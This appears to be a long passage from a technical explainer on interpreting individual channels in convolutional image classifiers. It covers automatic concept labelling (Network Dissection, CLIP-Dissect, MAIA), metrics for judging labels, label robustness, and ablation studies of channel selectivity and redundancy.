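The automatic labels are weakest in the early layers, partly because Broden has few words for simple patterns. A channel that people described as "horizontal lines" got the label "crosswalk". If the right concept is missing from Broden, the channel gets a low score or the name of something that looks similar.

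The task a network is trained on also affects its detectors. A network trained to colourize grey photographs had almost no colour detectors, since it never saw colour in its input. Networks trained to recognize scenes had more object detectors than networks trained to recognize objects, perhaps because recognizing a kitchen involves recognizing many objects. Among architectures, ResNet-152 had detectors for the most distinct concepts, but its last layer is also much wider, and VGG-16 had the most distinct concepts per channel.

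Zhou and colleagues also retrained an AlexNet from classifying ImageNet objects to classifying scenes, and compared the channel labels in its last convolutional layer before and after. Of the 256 channels, 139 kept their labels. One of the others changed from detecting white dogs to detecting waterfalls. In all but 8 of the 117 channels that changed, the old and new concepts looked similar, most often in shape or texture, so a channel's label can change even when the visual pattern it responds to stays similar.

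### Combining concepts

A one-word label is often too narrow. In a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, a set of 1.6 million photographs of 365 kinds of scene, Network Dissection labels channel 106 "bullring" with an IoU of 0.05. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, looked for labels that join several concepts with AND, OR and NOT. For channel 106, a label with three concepts reached an IoU of 0.12, and one with ten reached 0.17. The ten-concept label includes baseball fields, tennis courts and other sports grounds but excludes football fields, so bullrings are only one of the things the channel responds to.

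The program cannot try every formula that combines 1,105 concepts, so it uses beam search. It scores the single concepts, keeps the ten best, extends each by one more concept in every permitted way, and again keeps the ten best. Across the layer's 512 channels, the mean IoU rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with ten. Some increase is inevitable, because a search that allows ten concepts can still return a shorter formula. Mu and Andreas got better evidence by reading the formulas for 128 channels. They judged that 69% of these channels had learned a meaningful combination, while the others responded to at least some unrelated things.

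In 28 of the 88 meaningful cases, the words looked unrelated but the image regions looked related. For example, the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" belongs to a channel that detects vertical rails, for which Broden has no label. Other formulas, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", narrowed a concept.

Beam search may miss the best formula because it discards candidates early. La Rosa and Gilpin (2026), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, devised a search that always finds it. Their program calculates the highest and lowest IoU that each partial formula could have once complete, and drops any formula whose highest is below another's lowest. With Broden and formulas of up to three concepts, this takes about 96 minutes per channel, roughly as long as ordinary beam search.

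Beam search returned a different formula from the guaranteed search for 9% of channels in a ResNet-18, 23% in an AlexNet and 39% in DenseNet-161, a network with many more connections between layers. The loss in IoU was small. Among the affected ResNet-18 channels, the guaranteed search raised the mean from 0.073 to 0.077. The wording of the formula can matter more than the score, though. For one channel, beam search returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests the channel ignores ball pits in dining rooms. The dataset has no ball pits in dining rooms, so it could not test that exclusion. The guaranteed search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", with the same IoU.

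All these formulas describe only the strongest 0.5% of activations. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) instead split a channel's activations into several ranges and search for a formula for each. This method suits the "wheel" and "car" example above, where one label fits the highest activations and another fits the moderate ones.

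### Labels without pixel masks

Marking concepts pixel by pixel takes a lot of work and limits the labels to concepts chosen in advance. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) replaces these pixel masks with CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions to turn both into lists of numbers, which are similar when the image and text match. The method therefore works with any set of images and any list of words.

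The method has three steps. For every probing image $i$ (the images used for labelling) and every word $j$, CLIP gives a matching score, the inner product $P_{ij}=I_i\cdot T_j$ of the image's list and the word's list. The program next records the channel's mean activation on every image. Finally, it picks the word whose matching scores best fit the activations. Plain cosine similarity worked poorly, probably because it gives too much weight to the many images that barely activate the channel. The best measure was a variant of weighted pointwise mutual information:

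$$
\text{score}(t)=\log p(t\mid B)-\lambda \log p(t)
$$

Here $B$ is the set of images that activate the channel most, $p(t\mid B)$ is how well the word $t$ fits them, and $p(t)$ is how well it fits images in general. The constant $\lambda$ sets the penalty for words that fit almost any image. Suppose "animal" has a probability of 0.9 for the top images and 0.5 in general, while "heron" has 0.6 and 0.01. With $\lambda=1$, "animal" scores 0.59 and "heron" scores 4.09, so the channel is labeled "heron" even though "animal" fits the top images better. Oikarinen and Weng prefer a variant in which images can belong partially to $B$.

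Labelling methods can be tested on the last layer of a classifier, where each unit has a known class. On 267 such units of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, CLIP-Dissect found the exact class name for 58% and Network Dissection for 44%, using the same images and vocabulary. CLIP-Dissect also took only four minutes to label five layers of a ResNet-50.

The labels depend on the word list they are chosen from. For the last layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the average similarity between labels and true class names, out of a maximum of 1, was 0.42 with a list of 3,000 common English words and 0.53 with 20,000. It was 0.97 when the list was the ImageNet class names themselves. Hidden channels have no true class names to compare labels against. In an evaluation of 500 randomly chosen units, the labels were a good match for 65.5%.

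Other methods produce a phrase instead of choosing a word. Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues introduced one such method, MILAN, in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022). MILAN was trained on more than 50,000 human descriptions of the image regions that most activate units, with 15 images per unit, according to *DeViL* (2023). For a new channel, a captioning model proposes descriptions of the top regions, and MILAN selects among them with a score like the one above, which penalizes phrases that would suit any channel. *CoSy* (2024) points out that MILAN's reliance on these human descriptions limits it on other kinds of images.

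More recent systems run experiments. In MAIA (Shaham et al., 2024), a language model that can read images uses tools to look at a channel's top images, generate new ones from a text prompt, edit existing ones, and measure the activations, and it can revise its hypothesis based on the results. For example, it can test whether a channel detects dogs by removing the dog from a picture and checking whether the activation falls. In tests reported in *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), labelling 100 channels of a ResNet-50 with MAIA cost about $65, including second runs for about ten channels that had received no description. Smaller open models failed in the same tests, often because the code they wrote would not run. By October 2026, *AnyBottle* (2026) was using a shortened version of MAIA's instructions designed for models that run locally, which gives the agent 25 rounds of experiments before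 it has to conclude.

*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed loop instead of an agent that chooses its own tools. The loop starts with the names of ten ImageNet classes, five that activate the channel strongly and five chosen at random. In each round, a language model uses the scores so far to propose a new concept, an image generator makes five pictures of it, and the channel's mean activation on those pictures becomes the concept's score. After ten rounds, the language model also proposes a summary of the three highest-scoring concepts. One channel's label changed from "pool table" to "weightlifting", with "physical exercise" as the proposed summary. Like feature visualization, the loop is biased towards extreme images because it searches for high activations.

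### Which scores can tell a good label from a bad one?

A label can be too broad or too narrow. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, illustrate both errors with six images (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo) and a unit that responds to pets. The unit is active on the dogs and the cat. They define recall as the share of images activating the unit that show the concept, and precision as the share of images showing the concept that activate the unit.

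| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For a channel that responds to pets, the overly broad label "animal" gets the same recall as "pet", and the overly narrow labels "dog" and "cat" get the same precision as "pet". Only "pet" gets a perfect IoU.

Showing people a channel's top images and asking whether the label fits measures only recall. Bau and colleagues tested their labels this way, as did many others. A rater who sees fifteen dogs can reasonably accept the label "animal", even if the channel responds only to dogs.

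Oikarinen and colleagues found that 19 existing evaluation methods fit one framework. Each compares a list of a unit's activations with a list that records how far the concept is present in the same inputs. The methods differ in the comparison formula, the source of the concept list, the choice of inputs, and whether they compare whole images or smaller pieces such as pixels. The inputs should differ from the ones used to produce the label, because a label chosen to fit certain images tends to score better on them.

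To test the formulas, the researchers took labels known to be good and damaged them. In the missing labels test, they deleted the concept from a random half of the inputs that contained it, to imitate a label that is too narrow. In the extra labels test, they added it to random inputs until its frequency had doubled, to imitate one that is too broad. To pass a test, a formula had to score the damaged label lower by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of units.

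The tests covered real units from vision and language models and simulated units that match a concept perfectly. The middle columns below give the share of real units whose score fell. The last column shows how well each formula separated correct from incorrect labels for units whose function was known, where 1 is best.

| Formula | Missing labels | Extra labels | Known units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | 0.67 |
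| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | 0.80 |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | 0.72 |
| Inverse AUC | 52.8% | 100.0% | 0.76 |
| Mean activation difference | 59.8% | 99.3% | 0.70 |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | 0.81 |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 95.6% | 99.5% | 0.84 |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.88 |

Inverse AUC is the probability that an image with the concept activates the unit more than an image without it. Mean activation difference is the average activation on images with the concept minus the average on images without it. Of the 18 formulas tested, only five passed: IoU, correlation, the area under the precision-recall curve, cosine similarity, and the F1-score, which always ranks labels in the same order as IoU. However, cosine similarity is very sensitive to a unit's average activation.

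Most of the failures come from rare concepts. For example, a channel might have an activation of 10 on the 50 herons among ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and 0 on all others. If we wrongly label 50 more images as herons, accuracy falls only from 100% to 99.9%, because nearly all the images without herons are still labelled correctly, but IoU falls from 1 to 0.5. If we instead delete 25 of the heron labels, the average activation is still 10 on the labelled images and rises only from 0 to 0.005 on the others. The mean activation difference therefore hardly changes, while IoU again falls to 0.5. When a concept is present in more than a tenth of the inputs, every formula except recall passes the extra labels test on the simulated units.

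A good metric can also fail because of how an evaluation selects images. If half the images are chosen because they activate the unit most strongly, correlation behaves more like recall and fails the extra labels test.

These results weaken the evidence for labels checked with generated images. When a program generates pictures of herons, researchers know that those pictures contain herons, but not which of the ordinary comparison images do. The heron labels are therefore incomplete, and Oikarinen and colleagues conclude that such evaluations can only use formulas that fail the missing labels test.

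*CoSy* evaluates labels in this way, and Zaigrajew and colleagues used it for their main comparison. On 100 channels of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, their labels reached an AUC of 0.97, against 0.85 to 0.88 for three earlier methods. They also measured the correlation between each channel's activation on an image and how well the image fits the label, as scored by a CLIP-like model. This correlation was only about 0.08, compared with 0.03 to 0.07 for the earlier methods. The model's scores are noisy, which probably lowers the correlation. But the gap between the high AUC and the low correlation suggests that a label can name something that reliably activates a channel and still poorly predict the channel's activation on most images.

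Oikarinen and colleagues stress that passing the two tests does not make a formula sufficient. IoU still needs a threshold and ignores differences in activation strength on either side of it, which may be why correlation did better on the known units. Correlation is the more relevant measure for predicting activations on ordinary or perturbed images, provided that the concept list is reliable.

### Does the label survive a change of images?

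A label may also depend on which images the researchers used. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) found in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* that different probing datasets lead to very different explanations of the same model.

Part of the problem is sample size. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, derived how far a measured score can be from its true value. Suppose there are $|C|$ candidate concepts and $n$ independent probing images on which the channel is active, the concept is present, or both. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error in the IoU of every candidate is at most about

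$$
r=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|C|/\delta)}{2n}}
$$

For 1,000 concepts, 1,000 such images and $\delta=0.05$, the margin is 0.073, which is larger than the cut-off of 0.04. Reducing it to 0.01 would take about 53,000 images. The bound covers the worst case, so typical errors are smaller, but a small lead for one concept over another is still weak evidence. The margin grows slowly with the size of the vocabulary. With a billion candidate formulas instead of 1,000 concepts, it is only 0.11.

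Yan and colleagues also propose a practical check. It draws many random samples from the probing images, labels the channel using each sample, and reports a set of candidate concepts instead of just one. The size of the set depends on how often the labels disagree, and the procedure guarantees that the set contains the right concept with a chosen probability.

Adding noise to the probing images can also change the labels. In *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features*, Srivastava, Oikarinen and Weng (2023) added random noise to all the probing images and relabelled the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 5 of the 255 brightness levels, changed 6% of the Network Dissection labels. It changed 29% of the MILAN descriptions, counting only those that differed enough in meaning. Noise of 0.05, which is still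 hard to see, changed 18% and 42%, respectively. In a middle layer, even the stronger noise changed less than 1% of the Network Dissection labels.

The researchers then designed perturbations to change a label on purpose. For each selected image $x$, they used projected gradient descent to find a change $\delta$ that lowers the channel's average activation on pixels showing its current concept $c$ and raises it on pixels showing a target concept $t$:

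$$
\min_{\delta}\ \bar a_{c}(x+\delta)-\bar a_{t}(x+\delta)\qquad\text{with every pixel value changed by at most }\varepsilon
$$

Altering fewer than 10% of the images, with $\varepsilon$ at 4/255, made 96% of the channels in VGG-16's last convolutional layer lose their Network Dissection label. Forcing a particular new label was harder and worked for 57% of the channels at 6/255. Labels for objects, parts, scenes and materials were easier to change than those for colours and textures. In one case, the researchers changed a channel's label from "bus" to "bed" by altering 4% of the Broden images by at most 3/255. When they changed the same channel's MILAN description from buses to beds, the network's accuracy on the probing images fell by less than two percentage points, so checking accuracy would be a poor way to detect such tampering.

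These experiments measure the stability of a channel's label, which differs from the stability of the channel itself. Suppose noise multiplies all of a channel's activations by 1.5. The threshold rises by the same factor, so the mask and the label stay the same, but the next layer receives values 50% larger. If two concepts have IoUs of 0.051 and 0.050, a tiny change in a few activations can reverse their order and change the label, with almost no effect on the rest of the network.

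Late layers may therefore have more changed labels because noise disturbs their channels more, or because those channels' best and second-best concepts are closer together. Comparing the activations directly can distinguish between these explanations, which counting changed labels can't do.

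## Switching a channel off to test what it does

A concept label describes which images activate a channel, but not what later layers do with the activation. Suppose a channel in the last convolutional layer has an average activation of 8 on photographs with snow. If the next layer multiplies this by 0.5 to compute the "ski resort" logit, the channel adds 4 to the logit. If the weight is 0, the channel has no effect on the logit, and if the weight is −0.5, it subtracts 4. The channel's top images, synthetic image and IoU are the same in all three cases.

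To ablate a channel, researchers fix its activation at a value that doesn't depend on the image, leave the rest of the network unchanged, and measure how much worse the network does on test images. Freiesleben's second condition for a channel to represent a concept is that removing the channel must change how the network uses the concept. Testing for that change requires evidence of this kind.

### Choices in an ablation experiment

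Switching a channel off usually means setting its activation to zero. For a channel that outputs zero on most images, this is an ordinary value. But if a channel's activation always lies between 4 and 6, later layers never received a zero from it during training, so the damage may come from the unfamiliar value rather than the missing information. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), a paper on language models, also notes that zero is not guaranteed to be a neutral value.

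Mean ablation instead uses the channel's average activation, which would be about 5 in this example. Resample ablation uses the channel's activation on another randomly chosen input. That value is realistic, but it carries information about the wrong image. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) uses the constant that reduces the network's performance the least.

Replacing a channel's activation with its mean can do more damage than replacing it with zero. A channel with an activation of 10 on 5% of images and 0 on the rest has a mean of 0.5, a value it never takes. *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) compared the two methods on convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 and found that the mean did significantly more damage. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*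 (2024) reports the opposite for a language model. An ablation result is therefore more convincing if it holds for both replacement values.

Setting a kernel's weights to zero doesn't always set its activation to zero. In a network with batch normalization, the zeroed kernel outputs $x=0$ everywhere, and the normalization changes this to $\beta-\gamma\mu/\sigma$. With $\mu=0.3$, $\sigma=0.5$, $\gamma=1$ and $\beta=1$, the channel would still send 0.4 to the next layer from every position. In a ResNet, whatever the shortcut adds to the channel also remains.

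The damage depends heavily on the layer. Cheney, Schrimpf and Kreiman (2017), in *On the Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks*, removed random kernels from one layer of AlexNet at a time. The network lost more than 70% of its accuracy when they removed 30% of the kernels in the first layer, and more than 95% when they removed half. In the other convolutional layers, accuracy fell almost in proportion to the number of kernels removed.

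Finally, researchers have to choose whether to measure damage by overall accuracy or by accuracy on each class. In a test with 365 equally common classes, losing 23 percentage points on one class lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points. A channel that matters a great deal for one class can therefore seem useless when researchers measure only overall accuracy. The choice of measure accounts for much of the dispute over whether selective channels matter.

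### Do selective channels matter more?

The dispute concerns class selectivity, which Morcos and colleagues measured with an index borrowed from neuroscience. They averaged a channel's activation over all positions and over all test images of each class. With $\mu_{\max}$ as the highest class average and $\mu_{-\max}$ as the average over all the other classes, the index is

$$
\text{selectivity}=\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{-\max}}
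$$

A channel that averages 0.9 on the class it responds to most and 0.3 on the others has a selectivity of (0.9 − 0.3)/(0.9 + 0.3) = 0.5. Selectivity is 0 if the channel responds equally to all classes and 1 if it responds to only one.

A channel can have a high selectivity index and still carry little information about the class. Suppose there are ten equally common classes, and a channel has an activation of 1 for one class and 0 for the rest. Its selectivity is 1, but it provides only 0.47 bits of information about the class. If the activation is 1 for five classes instead, the selectivity falls to 0.38 but the information rises to 1 bit. For this reason, Morcos and colleagues repeated their experiments with mutual information, which measures these bits, and got similar results.

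One study set single units to zero in a small fully connected network trained on MNIST, an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, then compared the increase in each network's loss with the unit's selectivity. On MNIST, the rank correlation between the two was only 0.095. On CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, meaning that removing less selective channels tended to increase the loss more. Most of this correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In the ResNet-50, selective channels were also no more important than others.

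The same work found that networks that generalize well depend less on single units. Networks trained on randomly shuffled labels, which they could only memorize, lost accuracy faster than networks trained on correct labels as the researchers removed units. Batch normalization made networks more robust to losing units and made the units less selective. Morcos and colleagues concluded that highly selective units might even be harmful, and that studying such units, or synthesizing images that maximize a unit's activation, could be misleading.

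That conclusion would count against much of the work on labels and visualizations, but the researchers acknowledged that their experiments measured selectivity for classes rather than visual features. Many ImageNet classes are furry animals, so even a perfect fur detector would have low class selectivity.

The correlation on CIFAR-10 also pools channels from layers that differ in both selectivity and importance. Suppose two channels in an early layer have selectivities of 0.1 and 0.2, and removing each one lowers accuracy by 5 and 6 points, respectively. Two channels in a late layer have selectivities of 0.6 and 0.7, and removing each one lowers accuracy by 1 and 2 points. Within each layer, removing the more selective channel lowers accuracy more, but across all four channels, higher selectivity goes with a smaller drop, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox.

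Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, found such a reversal in fully connected networks. They ranked neurons by mutual information with the class and removed them in order. When they ranked all the neurons in the network together, removing the least informative ones did more damage than removing random ones, because most of the least informative neurons were in the first layer. When they ranked each layer separately, removing the most informative neurons generally did the most damage.

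This relationship was weak in networks with batch normalization. Morcos and colleagues used batch normalization in their convolutional networks, which may be why they found no relationship in the later layers even when they analysed each layer separately.

### Damage to single classes

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, again removed single channels but also recorded the accuracy for every class. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-18 on ImageNet and on Places365. In the AlexNet trained on scenes, removing a channel that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy for youth hostels by 23 points and for bedrooms by 15. Removing a channel that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy for the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half of the channels in the last convolutional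 layer, removing the channel lowered accuracy for at least one class by over 10 points.

Looking only at the worst-hit class exaggerates the damage somewhat, because chance alone will make some class do badly. Each Places365 class had 200 test images. If removing a channel flipped the result on ten images per class, with gains and losses equally likely, the typical change for a class would be 1.6 points, but the worst of the 365 classes would lose about 5. Chance could therefore explain many small drops, but not losses of 23 or 50 points.

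Zhou and colleagues also compared channels with random directions, which are subject to the same bias. As in the earlier comparison of interpretability, they rotated a layer's channels into random mixtures, but this time they set one mixture to zero and then reversed the rotation. If two channels have activations of 6 and 0, removing the direction halfway between them leaves 3 and −3, so the ablation affects both channels. In both AlexNet and ResNet-18, removing a single channel hurt the worst-hit class more than removing a random direction did. But random mixtures are again a weak baseline, because a mixture chosen for its effect on a class might matter more than any single channel.

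More selective channels tended to matter less for overall accuracy, as in the earlier work, but more for the worst-hit class. Switching off channels whose kernels had a larger sum of absolute weights tended to do more damage on both measures. This sum is 6 for the edge kernel from earlier. Engineers often use it to decide which channels to remove when they shrink a network. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) tests the assumption behind this practice, that larger weights matter more, on individual weights. It ranks every weight in a network by size and measures how much accuracy depends on each part of the ranking.

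Zhou and colleagues also tried to predict which class removing a channel would harm most. They trained a simple classifier on channels from three AlexNets and tested it on channels from two others. It was right for 38.7% of channels when given their IoU scores for every concept, and for 38.1% when given their selectivities for every class. Random guessing among 365 classes would be right 0.3% of the time. Concept scores thus carry information about a channel's use, though the predictions were wrong for most channels.

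### Removing the channels behind one class

A class may depend on several channels together. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, studied such groups in a VGG-16 trained on Places365. For each class, they removed the 512 channels of the last convolutional layer one at a time and ranked them by how much each removal hurt the network's recognition of that class. They ranked the channels on training images and measured the effect of removing whole groups on other images, so that quirks in the training images couldn't make channels appear important.

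Their accuracy for a class is balanced, so images of that class count as much in total as all other images. A network that recognizes 63% of ski resorts and almost never calls anything else a ski resort scores about 81%. One that never predicts "ski resort" scores 50%, the same as guessing.

The four most important channels for ski resorts detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing these four lowered the balanced accuracy from 81.4% to 64.0%. Removing larger groups had the following effects:

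| Channels removed | Balanced accuracy for ski resorts | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important for ski resorts | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The same pattern held across the 365 classes. Removing the 20 most important channels for a class reduced its balanced accuracy to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points. A small set of channels is both necessary and nearly sufficient for recognizing a class in this test. The test is fairly easy, though. Most other scenes contain no snow, so twenty channels could do well on the ski resort class without distinguishing a ski resort from a snowfield.

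Channels that were among the four most important for many classes also tended to have higher IoUs. This links the channels' labels to their use in the network, but the researchers first chose the channels by how much damage removing them did, and then looked at their labels. In another experiment, they chose channels by label before measuring any effect. They removed the 20 channels with the highest IoU for "tree" from a network that generates pictures of churches. The area covered by trees fell by 53.3%, while the buildings remained. The labels correctly predicted this effect, but nearly half of the tree area survived, so other channels must also help to produce trees.

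### Training networks to be less selective

These experiments remove channels from a finished network whose other weights developed alongside them. They can't show whether the network needed selective channels in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, therefore changed selectivity during training by adding a term to the loss:

$$
\text{loss}=\text{classification loss}-\alpha\,\overline{S}
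$$

Here $\overline{S}$ is the selectivity index averaged over the channels in each layer and then over the layers. A negative $\alpha$ penalizes selectivity and a positive $\alpha$ rewards it. With a classification loss of 1.20, an average selectivity of 0.35 and $\alpha=-1$, the total loss is 1.55. If selectivity drops to 0.22 and the classification loss stays the same, the total falls to 1.42. The researchers left out the output layer, where units have to be selective.

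In a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, lowering the average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. At a selectivity of 0.12, accuracy was back to its original level, and lower values reduced it further. A ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 lost only about 2 points of accuracy when its selectivity fell by a factor of 20. In a VGG-16, a tenfold reduction in selectivity lowered accuracy by about 1 point.

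Rewarding selectivity hurt all three networks. Even the smallest reward significantly reduced the ResNet-18's accuracy, and the largest brought it down to about 25%.

The penalty might only move selectivity from single channels into mixtures of channels. To check this, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the mixtures with the highest possible selectivity. That maximum fell as the penalty grew, so the selectivity hadn't simply moved. In the last two convolutional layers, however, mixtures could still be almost as selective as without the penalty.

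The experiment shows that a network can reach good accuracy without highly class-selective channels, but the selective channels in an ordinary network may still matter. A network trained under the penalty might recognize youth hostels without a bed channel, but the AlexNet that Zhou and colleagues studied lost 23 points when they removed its bed channel. All these accuracies are for clean images, and selectivity may affect accuracy on perturbed images differently.

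### Selectivity combined with activity

Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, suspected that selectivity predicts damage poorly because it ignores how active a channel is. They tested AlexNet, VGG-16, ResNet-101 and MobileNetV2, a smaller convolutional network, all trained on ImageNet. For each class and layer, they sorted the units into four equal groups by selectivity, then split each group into four by average activation. They set each of the 16 groups to zero and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking.

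In all four networks, classification suffered most when the units removed were both the most selective for the class and the most active. In AlexNet, removing this group from the third convolutional layer lowered the correct class's rank by nearly 300 places for images of bookcases. For images of juncos, a kind of bird, the drop never exceeded 60 places in any layer. The pattern was clearest in AlexNet and VGG-16, while in ResNet-101 and MobileNetV2, removing other groups could also do considerable damage.

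Hayne and colleagues defined selectivity as the difference between a unit's average activation on a class and its average activation on other classes. Averages of 9 and 3 give a difference of 6, while averages of 0.9 and 0.3 give only 0.6, although the selectivity index is 0.5 in both cases. Their measure therefore partly reflects the size of the activations.

Part of the effect of activity may also come from setting units to zero, which changes a unit that averages 9 much more than one that averages 0.9. Repeating the experiment with mean ablation would help to separate the effect of activity from that of the ablation method, since mean ablation removes the variation in a unit's activation but keeps its average.

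The same work compared ablation with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to recognize a class from the activations of a group of units. Probes did well both on units that respond strongly to the class and on units that respond to almost everything except the class. But removing the second group had little effect on the network's recognition of the class, so a group of units can contain information about a class that the network hardly uses.

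### How redundancy hides a channel's role

An ablation can also miss information that the network uses. Suppose channels A and B both detect snow, and each has an activation of 1. A later unit adds them but cannot exceed 1, and the network multiplies the result by 5 to get the "ski resort" logit. With both channels present, the sum is 2, so the unit outputs its maximum of 1 and the logit is 5. Removing either channel alone leaves the logit at 5, so testing them one at a time would suggest that neither matters, but removing both reduces the logit to 0.

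Amjad and colleagues had to remove about 250 neurons from the fourth hidden layer of their CIFAR-10 network before it lost all ability to classify, but 100 of those neurons were enough for full accuracy.

Dropout, which switches off random units during training, can encourage such copies because a network does better if it stores the same information in several places. When Zhou and colleagues applied dropout to half of the channels in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, removing any single channel from that layer afterwards did much less damage to the worst-hit class. The layer also had far fewer channels with recognizable concepts, and removing single channels from the preceding layer did more damage.

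Selectivity has the opposite weakness, since it can miss neurons that matter only in combination. Amjad and colleagues describe two neurons that are each on half the time, where the class is "yes" when exactly one of them is on. Either neuron alone gives no information about the class, so its selectivity and mutual information are 0, but together they determine the class. Removing either neuron would reveal its importance, because the other can't predict the class without it.

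Recent work suggests that overlap between channels is common. In *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers*, Shu (2026) reconstructed images from single channels in the late layers of four convolutional networks. Each reconstruction preserved the layout of the whole scene, including the background. However, the method works backwards through the earlier layers' responses to the same image, so some of the shared layout may come from those layers. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) reports that removing single units from a language model hardly changed its predictions because many units carried the same feature. It recommends removing the feature's direction from all of them at once.

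Testing every combination of channels is impractical, since there are more than a million for just 20 channels. *Neuron Shapley* (2020) instead estimates each channel's average effect over many combinations, using the Shapley value from game theory. In the snow example, whichever channel we add first raises the logit by 5, and the second adds nothing. Each channel's Shapley value is the average over both orders, which is 2.5.

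The method identified a small critical group among the 17,216 channels of Inception-v3, a successor to InceptionV1. Removing the top 10 reduced ImageNet accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 reduced it to 8%. Removing 20 random channels had no effect. Overall accuracy can therefore depend heavily on a few channels, even though removing most channels individually has almost no effect.

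### Which of these results conflict

Morcos and Zhou agree on the facts about overall accuracy but differ over whether it is the right measure of a channel's importance. It often is when the goal is to shrink a network. When the goal is to explain why a network misclassified a photograph of a ski resort, the loss of accuracy on that class is more relevant, and a channel's selectivity is a useful but imperfect guide to that loss.

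The training experiments are also compatible with the ablations, because Bau's results show that particular channels matter in one trained network, while Leavitt and Morcos show that another network can reach similar accuracy with much less selective channels.

Studies conflict on whether the more selective channels in a layer matter more. Amjad and colleagues found that they generally do, but Morcos and colleagues found no such relationship in later layers. The networks differed in architecture and in the use of batch normalization, and one group removed many units in sequence while the other removed one at a time. Varying these factors separately could show which is responsible for the different results.

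### Crediting channels without removing them

Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, introduced CODEC, a method that estimates what each channel adds to the output on each image. CODEC combines what activates a channel with how the channel affects the output. Neuroscientists call these the channel's receptive field and projective field.

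CODEC calculates contributions with integrated gradients. In a common form of this technique, the activations in a layer start from a baseline, such as zero, and rise gradually to their actual values $h$ on an image. At each step, the program computes how quickly the output $y$ changes with each activation. The contribution of activation $j$ is

$$
C_j=(h_j-h_j^{0})\int_0^1\frac{\partial y}{\partial h_j}\Big(h^{0}+t\,(h-h^{0})\Big)\,dt
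$$

where $h^0$ is the baseline and $t$ runs from 0 to 1. Adding $C_j$ over all positions in a feature map gives the channel's contribution. Melander and colleagues used ten steps and took the largest logit as $y$.

In the snow example, both channels rise together from 0 to 1. Their sum reaches the later unit's maximum when each channel is at 0.5. Until then, the logit's rate of increase with respect to each channel is 5, and afterwards it is 0. The average rate is 2.5, so each channel gets a contribution of 2.5, the same as its Shapley value.

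A simpler method multiplies a channel's activation by the gradient at its actual value. Here the later unit is already at its maximum, so the gradient is 0 and the method would give neither channel any credit, as happens when they are removed one at a time.

The contributions add up to the difference between the logit and its value at the baseline, which is 5 in this example. Because of this property, called completeness, redundant channels share the credit instead of all getting none. But a contribution of 2.5 doesn't mean that removing the channel would lower the logit by 2.5, and here removing one channel wouldn't change the logit at all.

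A channel's contribution can be positive or negative. In ResNet-50, an active channel can lower the predicted class's logit, which can't be seen from its activation alone. In early layers, channels with large positive contributions at some positions tended to have large negative ones at others, but this link weakened in later layers. At every layer tested, contributions were concentrated in fewer channels than activations were.

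To find channels that act together, Melander and colleagues calculated contributions for all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on the positive contributions. This small network reconstructs its input from a few recurring patterns, which they call modes. Although the autoencoder never received class labels, its modes matched ImageNet classes more closely than single channels or modes learned from activations did.

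Melander and colleagues used ablation to check the modes. For the class "black widow", they took the two best-matching modes and removed the 2% of channels with the most weight in them. Accuracy fell sharply for black widows but hardly changed for other classes. When they kept only the selected channels, the network could classify little except black widows. Across the 1,000 classes, disabling a class took fewer removals when the channels were chosen from contribution modes than from activation modes. They didn't test the modes against a ranking by ablation, such as the one Bau and colleagues used for ski resorts, so it is still unknown which method finds the critical channels better.

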